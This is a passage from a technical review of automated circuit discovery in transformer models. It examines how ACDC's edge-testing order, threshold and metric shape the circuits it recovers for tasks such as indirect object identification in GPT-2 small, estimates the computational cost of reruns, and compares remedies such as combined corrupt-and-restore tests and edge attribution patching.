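| Greater-than, task metric | 0.461 | 0.87 | 0.706 | 0.68 |
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.98 | 0.789 | 0.78 |
| IOI, task metric | 0.589 | 0.97 | 0.836 | 0.83 |

HISP's scores stayed within 0.03 of the earlier ones, so the prompts and reference circuits were probably similar. ACDC's score for greater-than with the task metric nearly doubled, and its docstring scores fell slightly. A different parent order could have contributed to these changes, since HISP does not use an order and would be unaffected. But Subnetwork Probing does not use one either, and its docstring score with KL divergence fell from 0.937 to 0.83, so the order cannot account for every change.

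The thresholds are another possible cause. Wang, Yang and colleagues used 21 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 3.16, and describe this as consistent with the original work. But the 2023 runs included thresholds of 0.00398 and 0.01585, which are not among these values, so the sweeps were not identical. Their description of the experimental setup does not give the parent order, so readers cannot tell from the published scores how much of the difference comes from the order.

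O'Neill and Bui write that the order in which ACDC visits parents significantly affects how well it identifies circuits. They present no experiment to support this, and the ACDC scores in their comparison come from the 2023 paper. For greater-than, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that circuits varied between random seeds, but the seeds may also have changed the prompts. No published test on greater-than or docstring appears to vary only the parent order. Such a test could start with the docstring model, because ACDC took Wang, Yang and colleagues only about four minutes on it, though they used IOI prompts.

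## Recovery of the IOI circuit

The circuit found by hand for indirect object identification (IOI) contains attention heads that can replace each other and heads that work against each other, so it is a natural place to look for errors caused by the order in which ACDC tests edges. ACDC's published IOI circuits leave out several kinds of head, but the threshold or the metric is a more likely cause of most of these omissions than the order.

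### The heads in the hand-found circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, as ACDC does. They replaced the signal from one head to a chosen group of later components, recorded the change in logit difference, then repeated this for the heads that mattered. The table shows their seven classes of heads, illustrated with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John.

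| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
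| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter mainly once the name movers are gone |

To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name after the first MLP and passed it directly through each head's value and output weights. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the name's score instead. When the sign of their output was flipped, they reproduced the name 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

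The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately and found that the logit difference roughly followed

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is random. The two signals therefore add up, and neither makes the other unnecessary. The heads that supply the position signal are not perfectly redundant either. Replacing the signal from 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 or 6.9 to the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference noticeably even when Wang and colleagues did it for one head at a time.

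When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, the outputs of both the backup heads and the negative heads changed. The negative heads suppressed the correct name less, and 10.7 even began to promote it. The logit difference fell by only 5%, but this is the net result of several changes, so it does not measure how much the backup heads contribute. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this. Chen, Jin and colleagues cite a similar "hydra effect" that Thomas McGrath and colleagues described in 2023, in which another component takes over when an important head or layer is removed.

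Wang and colleagues defined the backup class loosely, including every head outside the other classes whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of its eight heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. Removing the name movers cannot change what heads 9.0 and 9.7 compute, because both are in layer 9 and every name mover is in the same layer or a later one. If these two heads' effect on the output grew, later MLPs or the final normalisation must have treated the same signal differently.

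### From 26 heads to 1,041 edges

Conmy and colleagues' edge list for the IOI circuit has 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. About two thirds of the listed edges (690) connect heads and MLPs, and Wang and colleagues traced none of these connections. They report only that the model still performed well after they knocked out any single MLP except the first, and that it failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. So if ACDC drops an edge between an MLP and a head, there is little evidence that the edge belonged in the circuit.

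The reference circuit has a KL divergence of 0.44 nats and a lower logit difference than the full model. Conmy and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts.

A circuit can closely match the model's logit difference without including every class of head. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. They included the extra 13 heads in the larger circuit because they wanted it to contain everything that contributes, even components that matter only after others have failed. ACDC was not designed to find all such components, which accounts for some of the heads it omits.

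### What ACDC finds

Conmy and colleagues' main IOI run used a threshold of 0.0575 and returned nine heads, all of which belong to the circuit found by hand. They state that these nine heads are sufficient for the task. The run treated each head as a single node, which left 11,611 edges to test instead of 32,923. All 50 prompts used a single one of Wang and colleagues' 15 sentence templates, so the run could not detect the effect of an edge that matters only in sentences with a different structure.

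The paper contradicts itself about which classes the nine heads belong to. Appendix F.2 lists previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, but Appendix F.3 states that the circuit has no previous-token heads. The total doesn't show which appendix is correct, because four S-inhibition heads and three name movers make nine with two previous-token heads, two induction heads or two duplicate-token heads.

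Appendix F.3 fits better with how the circuit works. According to Wang and colleagues, previous-token heads act through the induction heads, which use their output to find the earlier occurrence of the name. In a circuit with previous-token heads but neither induction nor duplicate-token heads, the S-inhibition heads would get no information about which name occurred twice. The negative heads are absent according to both appendices, and neither mentions backup heads among the nine.

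A second run, at a threshold of 0.00398, kept 443 edges. It recovered the previous-token heads and both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, along with edges between those two. The 443 edges could cover at most 43% of the reference, and they covered less because some involved heads outside the hand-found 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the second run also split each head into queries, keys and values.

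The lower threshold is still the most likely reason why the negative heads appeared. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% in Wang and colleagues' data. If removing an edge from the intact model raised this probability and lowered all other tokens' probabilities in proportion, it would have to rise to about 66% for ACDC to keep the edge at a threshold of 0.0575. At 0.00398, a rise to about 54% would be enough. A negative head could therefore clearly affect the answer and still fall well short of the higher threshold.

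The 9.2 and 11.11 results are harder to judge. Conmy and colleagues call the additional heads extraneous, but the reference circuit may be incomplete. If the run used the decreasing head order given in the paper's main text, 11.11 was the first head ACDC tested at the output, before it had deleted the edge from any other head. In that case, if ACDC kept the edge from 11.11 to the output, the edge mattered in a nearly intact model, and earlier deletions cannot explain why ACDC kept it.

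When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold. Removing the edge from a negative head to the output raises the logit difference, so the pruning rule deletes that edge at every positive threshold.

The metric alone is enough to explain why this run lacks the negative heads, and reordering the tests would not restore them. ACDC decides on all the edges into the output before it tests the edges into any head, so head 10.7 still suppresses the correct name when ACDC tests it. Wang and colleagues saw 10.7 reverse this effect only after they had replaced the name movers' output everywhere in the model.

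### Working backwards through the head classes

The edges into the output are the first that ACDC tests. In the decreasing order, it reaches the relevant heads in this sequence:

| Layer | Heads in the order of testing |
|---|---|
| 11 | 11.10 (negative), 11.9 and 11.2 (backup) |
| 10 | 10.10 (backup), 10.7 (negative), 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1 (backup), 10.0 (name mover) |
| 9 | 9.9 (name mover), 9.7 (backup), 9.6 (name mover), 9.0 (backup) |

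ACDC discards the backup heads mainly because it tests single edges, although Conmy and colleagues did not check this by changing the order. ACDC tests six of the eight backup heads before any name mover, while the name movers are still active, but testing them later would not change much. Deleting a name mover's edge to the output leaves the backup heads' inputs intact and so does not activate them. Testing single edges also helps ACDC find the name movers, which an algorithm that removed whole heads might classify as unimportant.

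Some order dependence is still possible at the output, because several backup heads push slightly towards the right name even in the intact model. Like the ten small edges in the earlier example, their edges may survive only if ACDC tests them late. Some of these edges may also replace each other directly, as in the OR gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues found on this task.

The negative heads can also affect the other tests. Deleting the edge from 11.10 moves the prediction towards the right name. Removing a weak helper afterwards moves it back, so the helper looks less important than it is. Because 11.10 is in the last layer, ACDC tests it before all three name movers, whatever the order of heads within each layer. Head 10.7 can come before or after 10.0, but always comes before 9.6 and 9.9. The experiment that reordered heads within layers could therefore change only part of this interaction.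 Testing the rest would require mixing the layers in the parent order, which the algorithm allows.

The order does little to explain why the negative heads are missing. ACDC tests 11.10's edge to the output near the start, when few deletions can hide its effect. If ACDC has deleted 11.10 by the time it reaches 10.7, removing 10.7 pushes the prediction further in the same direction and adds more divergence than it would in the intact model, so ACDC is more likely to keep 10.7. ACDC would be more likely to delete the negative heads if it tested them after deleting many weak helpers, because removing a negative head would then bring the prediction back towards the original.

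The order could matter more for heads earlier in the circuit. The S-inhibition heads receive information about the repeated name from both induction heads and duplicate-token heads. ACDC tests the induction heads in layers 5 and 6 before the duplicate-token heads in layers 3 and 0. Wang and colleagues' results rule out perfect redundancy among the four main heads, but a threshold of 0.0575 may still be high enough for ACDC to favour the duplicate-token heads, deleting the edges it tests first and keeping later ones because removing them would have a larger effect once the earlier edges are gone.

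If no induction head can reach the output, the path from the previous-token heads through the induction heads is useless, so ACDC would remove the previous-token heads too. This could explain why Appendix F.3 reports no previous-token heads, but their effect could equally have been below the threshold. Running ACDC again with the early layers first among the parents of each S-inhibition head would help to decide between these explanations. If induction heads and previous-token heads appeared while duplicate-token heads disappeared, the order would be responsible.

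### Three edges through a negative head

The most puzzling IOI result is the three-edge circuit that Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted from their DiscoGP circuits. Its edges form a single path from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. This path gives the 86.7% accuracy reported above, with every other edge set to zero.

It is surprising that a negative head produces the right answer, but the repeated name in the prompt plausibly explains it. In the three-edge circuit, 10.7's queries and keys receive only zeros, so they no longer depend on the prompt, and the head should attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. Its values still carry the identity of each token, and it lowers the score of the names it attends to. Because "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, the head lowers the score of "John" about twice as much,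 so "Mary" ends up with the higher score.

This explanation is an inference from the circuit's structure and from Wang and colleagues' copying test. If it is right, the circuit counts names instead of using the mechanism described above. Prompts in which both names occur twice would test this, because a circuit that only counts names should do no better than chance on them. Wang and colleagues built such prompts by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the full model still preferred the right name on about 77% of them.

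Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model, again with zero ablation.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Redundancy, in which the model can lose one edge but not two, does not explain this result well. Redundant edges normally lie on parallel paths, but these three lie on the same one. Cutting any of them stops the signal that travels along the whole path, so a further cut should add little unless it affects something else. After two cuts, the model also ranks the wrong name above the right one on more than two thirds of the prompts, whereas a model that had only lost the information it needs would be wrong on about half.

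Cutting the edge from the first MLP to 10.7's values leaves accuracy at 99.9%. Then cutting the edge from 10.7 to the output lowers it to 31.6%, although this second cut removes only what the head writes there without that MLP's input. The drop is hard to explain because cutting the output edge alone removes everything 10.7 writes directly to the output, and accuracy stays at 99.8%. The head can still influence the answer through later heads and MLPs, so the two cuts could interact this way, but the interaction would have to be very strong.

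Chen, Jin and colleagues use the result to argue that no single edge is indispensable, but they do not offer a mechanism for the drop. Removing all three edges from previously found circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the researchers prohibited all three, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they split the prompts by name order and searched each half separately. The resulting circuits worked well with less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

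That last step is weaker evidence than it seems, because splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half of the prompts, and always the second in the other. A circuit can therefore succeed by choosing a position, without detecting which name occurs twice. The separate searches show that the three edges are unnecessary for these easier tasks, but not that the model can do the combined task without them.

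The removal result comes from one experiment on GPT-2 small, with zero ablation and a measure that compares only two names. It needs replication, preferably with resample ablation and KL divergence, and a check that the removals do what the table implies. If the pattern holds, it would be a joint effect that parent order could not change. ACDC always tests the edge from 10.7 to the output first, then the edge into 10.7, then the edge into the first MLP. With the rest of the model intact and a threshold between the effects of one and two removals, it would delete the output edge and keep the other two.

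## What the search costs in forward passes

Rerunning ACDC's search in a different order, at a lower threshold, or with several edges removed together could settle many of the open questions about its circuits. Whether this is practical depends mainly on the number of forward passes required, each of which is one run of the model over the whole prompt set.

ACDC needs one forward pass for each edge it tests. Before the first test, it also runs the full model once on the corrupted prompts and once on the clean ones. It needs no extra pass to measure the current graph's divergence, because it already did so when it tested the last deletion it accepted. The total number of passes is therefore at most the number of edges plus two.

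### Counting the edges

In GPT-2 small, a head in layer $\ell$ has $1 + 13\ell$ parents, namely the embedding plus the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer. Each parent has separate edges to the head's queries, keys and values. An MLP also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer, and the output reads from the embedding and every head and MLP. Three more edges inside each head connect its queries, keys and values to its result. The same counting method works for the two smaller models, which have eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

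| Edges | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | Docstring model (4 layers) | Induction model (2 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into queries, keys and values | 31,320 | 1,248 | 240 |
| Into MLPs | 1,014 | 0 | 0 |
| Into the output | 157 | 33 | 17 |
| Inside heads | 432 | 96 | 48 |
| Total | 32,923 | 1,377 | 305 |

Conmy and colleagues do not publish this breakdown, but it reproduces all three of their totals. Neither their paper nor the README of *Automatic Circuit Discovery* states whether the program tests the edges inside heads or only counts them. The choice makes a difference of 1.3% for GPT-2 small and 16% for the induction model. Testing them can also save passes, because deleting the edge from a head's queries to its result makes every edge into those queries irrelevant.

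The number of forward passes depends considerably on the choice of graph. Treating each head as a single node cuts the number of edges to about a third, while giving each token position its own nodes multiplies it by roughly the length of the prompt. For prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", where the model has to supply the right pronoun, Conmy and colleagues gave five of the tokens their own nodes and grouped the rest, so the graph grew about sixfold instead of tenfold. With this graph, they found that MLP 7 was important at the word "is", which a graph without positions could not have shown.

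### Larger models

For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and one MLP per layer, the number of edges is

$$E = 3H\left[L + \frac{(H+1)L(L-1)}{2}\right] + \frac{(H+1)L(L+1)}{2} + \big[1 + L(H+1)\big] + 3LH.$$

The four terms correspond to the four rows of the table above. The first dominates in a large model, and its largest part is $1.5H^2L^2$. Since $HL$ is the total number of heads, the number of edges grows roughly with the square of that total. For GPT-2 small, $1.5H^2L^2$ gives 31,104 edges, about 6% too low.

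| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges | Relative to GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,923 | 1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 233,029 | 7 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 812,863 | 25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 2,238,625 | 68 |

Each pass through GPT-2 XL also takes roughly 12 times as much arithmetic as a pass through GPT-2 small, because XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and small has about 124 million. Testing every edge in XL would take about 800 times as much arithmetic as in small. Syed and colleagues' gradient method scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the size of the model.

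### Why the number of tests varies

ACDC rarely has to test every edge, because it can skip the inputs of components that are already cut off from the output. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) accordingly writes the cost of a run at threshold $\tau$ as a preparatory cost plus a sum over the edges examined:

$$W(\tau) = W_{\text{pre}}(\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_\tau} W_{\tau,j}.$$

Here $N_\tau$ is the number of edges that ACDC examines, and $W_{\tau,j}$ is the number of forward passes the $j$-th test takes. If the threshold is so high that ACDC deletes every edge into the output, an implementation that skips tests whose results are already known stops after 157 tests on GPT-2 small. Lower thresholds leave more components connected, and each connected component adds its incoming edges to those ACDC must test. A head in the first layer adds three edges and a head in the last layer adds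 432, not counting the edges inside the head.

The order also affects the number of tests. Suppose two heads, one in layer 3 and one in layer 9, can replace each other and matter only through their edges to the output. If ACDC tests the later layer first, it deletes the edge from the layer 9 head and keeps the layer 3 head, which has 120 incoming edges to test. In the opposite order, it keeps the layer 9 head, which has 354. The two runs then test different parts of the model, so the difference may grow or shrink.

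The threshold alone is a poor guide to running time, and so is the number of edges kept. A circuit with 400 edges spread over many components requires more tests than one with 400 edges concentrated on a few. Comparing the speed of two versions of ACDC therefore requires the number of forward passes each one made. The code in *edge attribution patching* records this number for every threshold.

### Running times

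Conmy and colleagues' main IOI run, with undivided attention heads, took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Larger experiments that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Conmy and colleagues do not expect such large circuits to matter much for circuit discovery, but these runs supplied most of the points on their ROC curves and so took up much of the computing time behind the published AUCs.

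Wang, Yang and colleagues timed ordinary ACDC on three models, using IOI prompts, a threshold of 0.001 and a different NVIDIA GPU, the H20. Dividing each model's time by its number of edges gives a lower bound on the average time per test, since ACDC may have skipped some edges.

| Model | Edges | Running time | Seconds per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,923 | 99 min 18 s | 0.18 |
| Docstring model | 1,377 | 4 min 3 s | 0.18 |
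| Induction model | 305 | 28 s | 0.09 |

GPT-2 small has 24 times as many edges as the docstring model, and ACDC took 24.5 times as long to run on it. The time per edge is almost the same even though GPT-2 small is much larger, which suggests that something other than the model's arithmetic takes most of the time. Editing edges is a likely candidate. In an ordinary pass, all heads in a layer read the same residual stream, but once ACDC has deleted different edges for different heads, the program has to assemble a separate input for each head's queries, keys and values. Conmy and colleagues note that their techniques generally slow down forward passes.

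If each test also took 0.18 seconds in the 8-minute run, ACDC made about 2,700 tests, less than a quarter of the 11,611 possible. This is a rough estimate because the hardware and prompts differed, but it is consistent with the run ending with nine heads.

By the same figures, a run that took 99 minutes on GPT-2 small would take just under five days on GPT-2 XL if the time per edge stayed the same, and about eight weeks if it rose in proportion to the arithmetic. Both estimates assume that ACDC tests a similar share of the edges in both models.

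### Repeating the search in other orders

Running ACDC in $R$ different orders takes about $R$ times as much computation as one run. Reusing the stored corrupted values saves only one pass per run. With the timings above, 20 orders would take 33 hours on GPT-2 small and 81 minutes on the docstring model. Running each order on a separate GPU would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation. Repeating a whole ROC sweep of 21 thresholds in 20 orders requires 420 runs, which on GPT-2 small would take up to 29 days on one GPU if each took as long as the run at 0.001.

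The number of orders required depends on how much redundancy there is to find. If two edges are interchangeable and each is equally likely to survive, it takes three random orders on average until each has survived at least once. With ten interchangeable edges, of which only one survives per run, the average is

$$10\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 29$$

orders, or about two days of computation on GPT-2 small. The calculation applies to one group of edges. Several groups would need more runs before every edge in all of them had appeared.

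Targeted reruns can take fewer forward passes, because two orders that first differ late in the search share everything before that point. For example, to test whether parent order caused ACDC to lose the induction heads on IOI, one would reorder the parents of the S-inhibition heads, which are in layers 7 and 8. A program could save the graph just before ACDC reaches the layer 8 heads and start every new run from there. About 45% of GPT-2 small's edges enter components that ACDC has finished with by then. A rerun that reorders the edges into the output can't reuse any earlier results, because ACDC tests those edges first.

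Other methods can repeat a search with almost no extra computation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) builds many circuits from different samples of the data in ResNet-101, an image-recognition network. A thousand separate runs took about 1,007 seconds, while storing each image's scores once and building every circuit from them took 2.4 seconds. ACDC cannot reuse stored scores this way, because a new order soon produces combinations of deleted edges that no earlier run has measured.

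### Testing edges together

Running the search several times with the edges in different orders gives only indirect evidence of their joint effects. Testing every pair of edges would measure these effects directly, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of edges, and so with the fourth power of the number of heads.

| Set of tests | Number of passes | Time at the rates above |
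|---|---|---|
| All pairs, induction model | 46,360 | 71 minutes |
| All pairs, docstring model | 947,376 | 2 days |
| All pairs, GPT-2 small | 542 million | 3 years |
| All groups of three, GPT-2 small | 5.9 trillion | 34,000 years |

Testing all pairs is therefore practical on the docstring model, where it could identify redundant pairs without relying on any search order. On GPT-2 small, finishing the test within a few days would take hundreds of GPUs.

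Testing only pairs of edges that enter the same input reduces the number of pairs on GPT-2 small to about 1.6 million, which would take three to four days on one GPU. An input here means the input to a single MLP, to the output, or to one head's queries, keys or values. The three edges inside each head also form a group. These are the pairs that can form a gate at one receiver, like the OR gate in the toy transformer. The restriction would miss edges whose effects meet only further on, such as two routes that enter different heads and can substitute for each other at the output.

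One could also test pairs only within the circuit that ACDC returned. A circuit with 443 edges, like the one from the IOI run at 0.00398, has 97,903 pairs, which would take about five hours to test. But these tests cannot recover a redundant edge that ACDC has already deleted. That would require pairing each of the 443 edges with each of the 32,480 deleted ones, for a total of 14.4 million tests and about a month of computation.

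Even a finished circuit can have too many pairs of edges to test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and compares the resulting circuits with those in the original models. Testing all pairs in the original circuits would have taken less than a day in only 15 of 32 cases. Exhaustive tests of subsets and pairs needed a median of 55 times as many ablations in the original circuits as in the condensed ones. But the further training changes the model, so a redundant connection in the original may no longer exist in the version that researchers can feasibly test.

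### Making each test faster

Lower numerical precision reduces the compute each test needs, but Wang, Yang and colleagues found that converting all weights and activations from 32 to 8 bits lowered the AUC on IOI with KL divergence from 0.98 to 0.53. An edge's effect can be smaller than the smallest step the 8-bit format can represent, or disappear when the model adds it to a much larger number. The measured change is then zero, so ACDC prunes the edge at any positive threshold.

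PAHQ keeps the head whose outgoing edge is under test at 32 bits and computes the other heads at 8 bits. MLPs and other components use a 16-bit format. The full-precision weights stay in ordinary memory, and the program copies them to the GPU when needed. The next edge is usually known before the current test ends, so the program can avoid waiting by copying the next weights while the GPU is still doing low-precision calculations.

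PAHQ reduced the 99-minute run on GPT-2 small to under 21 minutes and its memory use from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes, while the AUC on IOI fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Most of the speedup depends on the scheduling, since the run still took 94 minutes with neither the separate copying nor the parallel calculations. At 21 minutes per run, 20 orders would take about 7 hours instead of 33.

The PAHQ paper is unclear about whether the method preserves ACDC's sequential test. The main text describes testing edges one at a time, but the pseudocode in the appendix scores all remaining edges on the same graph, removes every edge below the threshold together, and then repeats. The pseudocode also restores clean values in a corrupted run and measures the change at the receiving component instead of in the model's output. In that version, the order of edges within a round would make no difference, but both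 inputs of an AND gate could be removed in the same round, since restoring either one alone has no effect.

The reported runs fit the sequential description better. Wang, Yang and colleagues plot the number of remaining edges over about 500 steps for ordinary ACDC and 700 for PAHQ. Scoring every remaining edge in each of hundreds of rounds would take longer than the reported running times. If a step processes one component, as in the ACDC library, the extra steps suggest that more components stayed connected under PAHQ, so lower precision probably changed some decisions. A comparison of orders would therefore have to use the same precision throughout, because the effects of rounding could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the order.

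For the three larger GPT-2 models, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested edges in batches of four to six. At a threshold of 0.01, they report divergences of 0.85 to 0.93 nats, compared with 0.79 for ordinary ACDC on GPT-2 small. They do not report running times. They could not run ordinary ACDC on the larger models, so they had no baseline for measuring how much batching changed the circuits.

The effect of batching depends on what happens when several edges in a batch fall below the threshold, which the paper does not explain. If the program tests each edge separately against the same graph and then deletes all those below the threshold, the tests are no longer sequential. It could delete both inputs of an OR gate, where ordinary ACDC keeps one. The result would depend on which edges shared a batch.

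A batch can also reproduce the sequential search exactly. For four edges, the program would run four copies of the model in parallel, with the first edge removed, the first two, the first three, and all four. Each copy tests one edge as if ACDC had already deleted the earlier ones. If the third edge is necessary, the program accepts the first two deletions, keeps the third edge, and tests the fourth again. This wastes few forward passes as long as most tests end in a deletion.

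The order in which ACDC visits components also lets a program skip some computation without changing the result. The parents of the component being tested still produce their full-model outputs, so the program can store those outputs once and start each pass at that component's layer. Most edges in GPT-2 small enter later layers, so an average test would recompute only a little over a third of the layers. In deeper models the share approaches one third. If assembling the inputs takes most of the time, the actual speedup will depend on how much of that work the program can also skip.

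The code in *edge attribution patching* uses gradient scores to remove edges before ACDC starts. ACDC then tests only the remaining edges, one at a time. Changing the parent order cannot restore an edge removed in the first step.

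## Ways to reduce order dependence

### Several orders

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search with the edges in several random orders, without changing ACDC's test. The user must then choose whether to keep the smallest circuit, only the edges that all the circuits share, or every edge found in any of them.

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, try several pruning orders and keep the smallest circuit. They study a transformer with 18 components that predicts radar readings from a person's recorded movements, and look for the components that make it follow the Doppler law, which relates a moving target's speed to a shift in frequency. Their search starts with an empty circuit and adds the most helpful component at each step until the circuit recovers a set share of the model's agreement with the law. It then tries eight random orders for pruning the components it has just added,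 continuing in each order until it can remove nothing more. It keeps the smallest result, raises the target and continues from that circuit. At the highest target, nine components recovered 91% of the agreement.

This is weak evidence about the value of reordering. Chen, Parker and Arora do not report whether the eight orders gave different circuits. There may also have been little to reorder, because the circuit never grew by more than three components from one target to the next.

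Keeping the smallest circuit also cannot restore redundant inputs. A circuit with one input of an OR gate is as faithful as a circuit with both and has one edge fewer, so this rule always selects it. In the earlier example of a helper and a suppressor, the rule selects the circuit that has lost both. The radar model may contain redundant heads. Two of its heads attend mainly to the earliest frames, but one is in the smallest circuit and the other joins only at the highest target. Chen, Parker and Arora take this as a sign that the two may overlap.

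Keeping only the shared edges is worse for redundant inputs. If some orders keep one input of a two-input OR gate and other orders keep the other, the intersection contains neither input, and the gate fails even though it worked in each individual circuit. The intersection is more relevant to finding which components are necessary. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define a necessary circuit as the components that belong to every minimal circuit capable of the behaviour. Neither input of an OR gate is necessary in this sense.

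Taking the union of the edges kept in different orders recovers both inputs, given enough orders. It also recovers the ten small edges from the earlier example, of which each order keeps five. After four random orders, the union contains more than nine of them on average, and the intersection fewer than one. But the union cannot recover an edge that ACDC deletes in every order, such as the suppressor at a threshold of 0.03. In that case the union contains only the helper and has a loss of 0.0225, compared with 0.0025 for the circuit with neither edge. The union also includes every superfluous edge that any run kept.

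Counting how often each edge survives, and which edges survive together, would preserve more information than any of these rules. The two inputs of an OR gate each survive in about half of the runs, but never in the same run. Two of the ten small edges also each survive in half of the runs, but they survive together in 22% of runs. The intersection, union and averages that Chen, Jin and colleagues report for their reordered ACDC runs cannot distinguish these cases.

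### Corrupting and restoring

Chen, Yang and colleagues mention reordering as a way to find the missing inputs of OR gates, but object that the number of combinations to test grows too fast. They change the test instead. For each edge, their version of ACDC makes one trial on the clean prompt, with the edge carrying its corrupted value, and one on the corrupted prompt, with the edge carrying its clean value. It deletes the edge only if the two increases in divergence add up to less than the threshold:

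$$\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)\big] + \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde G\,\|\,\tilde H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde G\,\|\,\tilde H)\big] < \tau.$$

The tilde marks the corrupted prompt, where deleted edges carry clean values. Each test now takes two forward passes instead of one.

Using both terms removes the order dependence for a single gate. With the probabilities used earlier, corrupting one input of an OR gate has no effect, so the first term is zero. Restoring one input in the corrupted run raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second term is 0.511 nats. For an AND gate, the first term is 0.368 nats and the second is zero. At any threshold up to 0.368, the search therefore keeps all inputs of both gates, whatever order it tests them in. The two terms are not on the same scale, since the same change in probability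 gives a larger value when it starts from the corrupted run.

The new rule reduces order dependence much less in the other two patterns. If small effects add up in the same way in both runs, each test gives twice the old value, which is equivalent to halving the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the search then keeps eight of the ten small edges instead of five, but the order still determines which eight. The search keeps both the helper and the suppressor at 0.03, but at 0.06 the original order dependence returns in full. Adding the terms also creates a new risk, because after earlier deletions, removing an edge can bring one run closer to its reference, and this gain can hide a substantial loss in the other.

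Gates in sequence also remain a problem. In the earlier example with two AND gates feeding an OR gate, the combined rule keeps both edges into the OR gate. It then deletes the first AND input it tests, because neither corrupting nor restoring that input alone changes the output. The resulting circuit has five of the six edges, and the testing order determines which AND input is missing.

Chen, Yang and colleagues evaluated the combined test on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical task in which the model must choose between words such as "themselves" and "herself". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, so that a circuit could not do better just by having more edges. To measure completeness, they removed each circuit from GPT-2 small and recorded the KL divergence and accuracy of what remained. The model did noticeably worse after losing a circuit found with the combined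 test than after losing an ordinary one. They show this result as curves and do not state the size of the difference for ACDC.

This measure of completeness is coarse, because removing a single bottleneck can disable the task even if the circuit lacks many redundant edges. For example, Chen, Jin and colleagues ran DiscoGP from 20 random starts. Removing one of the resulting circuits from the model left an average accuracy of 46% on IOI, so each circuit appeared complete. But the circuits had an average of 987 edges, and only 20 edges were common to all of them.

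ACDC circuits found with the combined test are about as faithful to the full model's output as ordinary ones, while circuits found only by restoring clean values are less faithful. The gate argument predicts this, since one input of an OR gate is enough for faithfulness. Chen, Yang and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better, and they consider their contribution mainly theoretical. They suggest that the benefit may come when researchers edit models. If one task uses an edge that has to be removed for another task, it helps to know that the edge is one input of an OR gate, because the first task can then do without it.

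### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids sequential tests by estimating the effect of every edge on the intact model. It runs the model once on the corrupted prompts and once on the clean ones, and stores each component's output. A backward pass through the clean run then gives the gradient of a metric $L$ with respect to each component's input, that is, how quickly the metric changes as the input changes. The score of the edge from $w$ to $v$ is

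$$s(w \to v) = (\tilde u_w - u_w) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{input}(v)},$$

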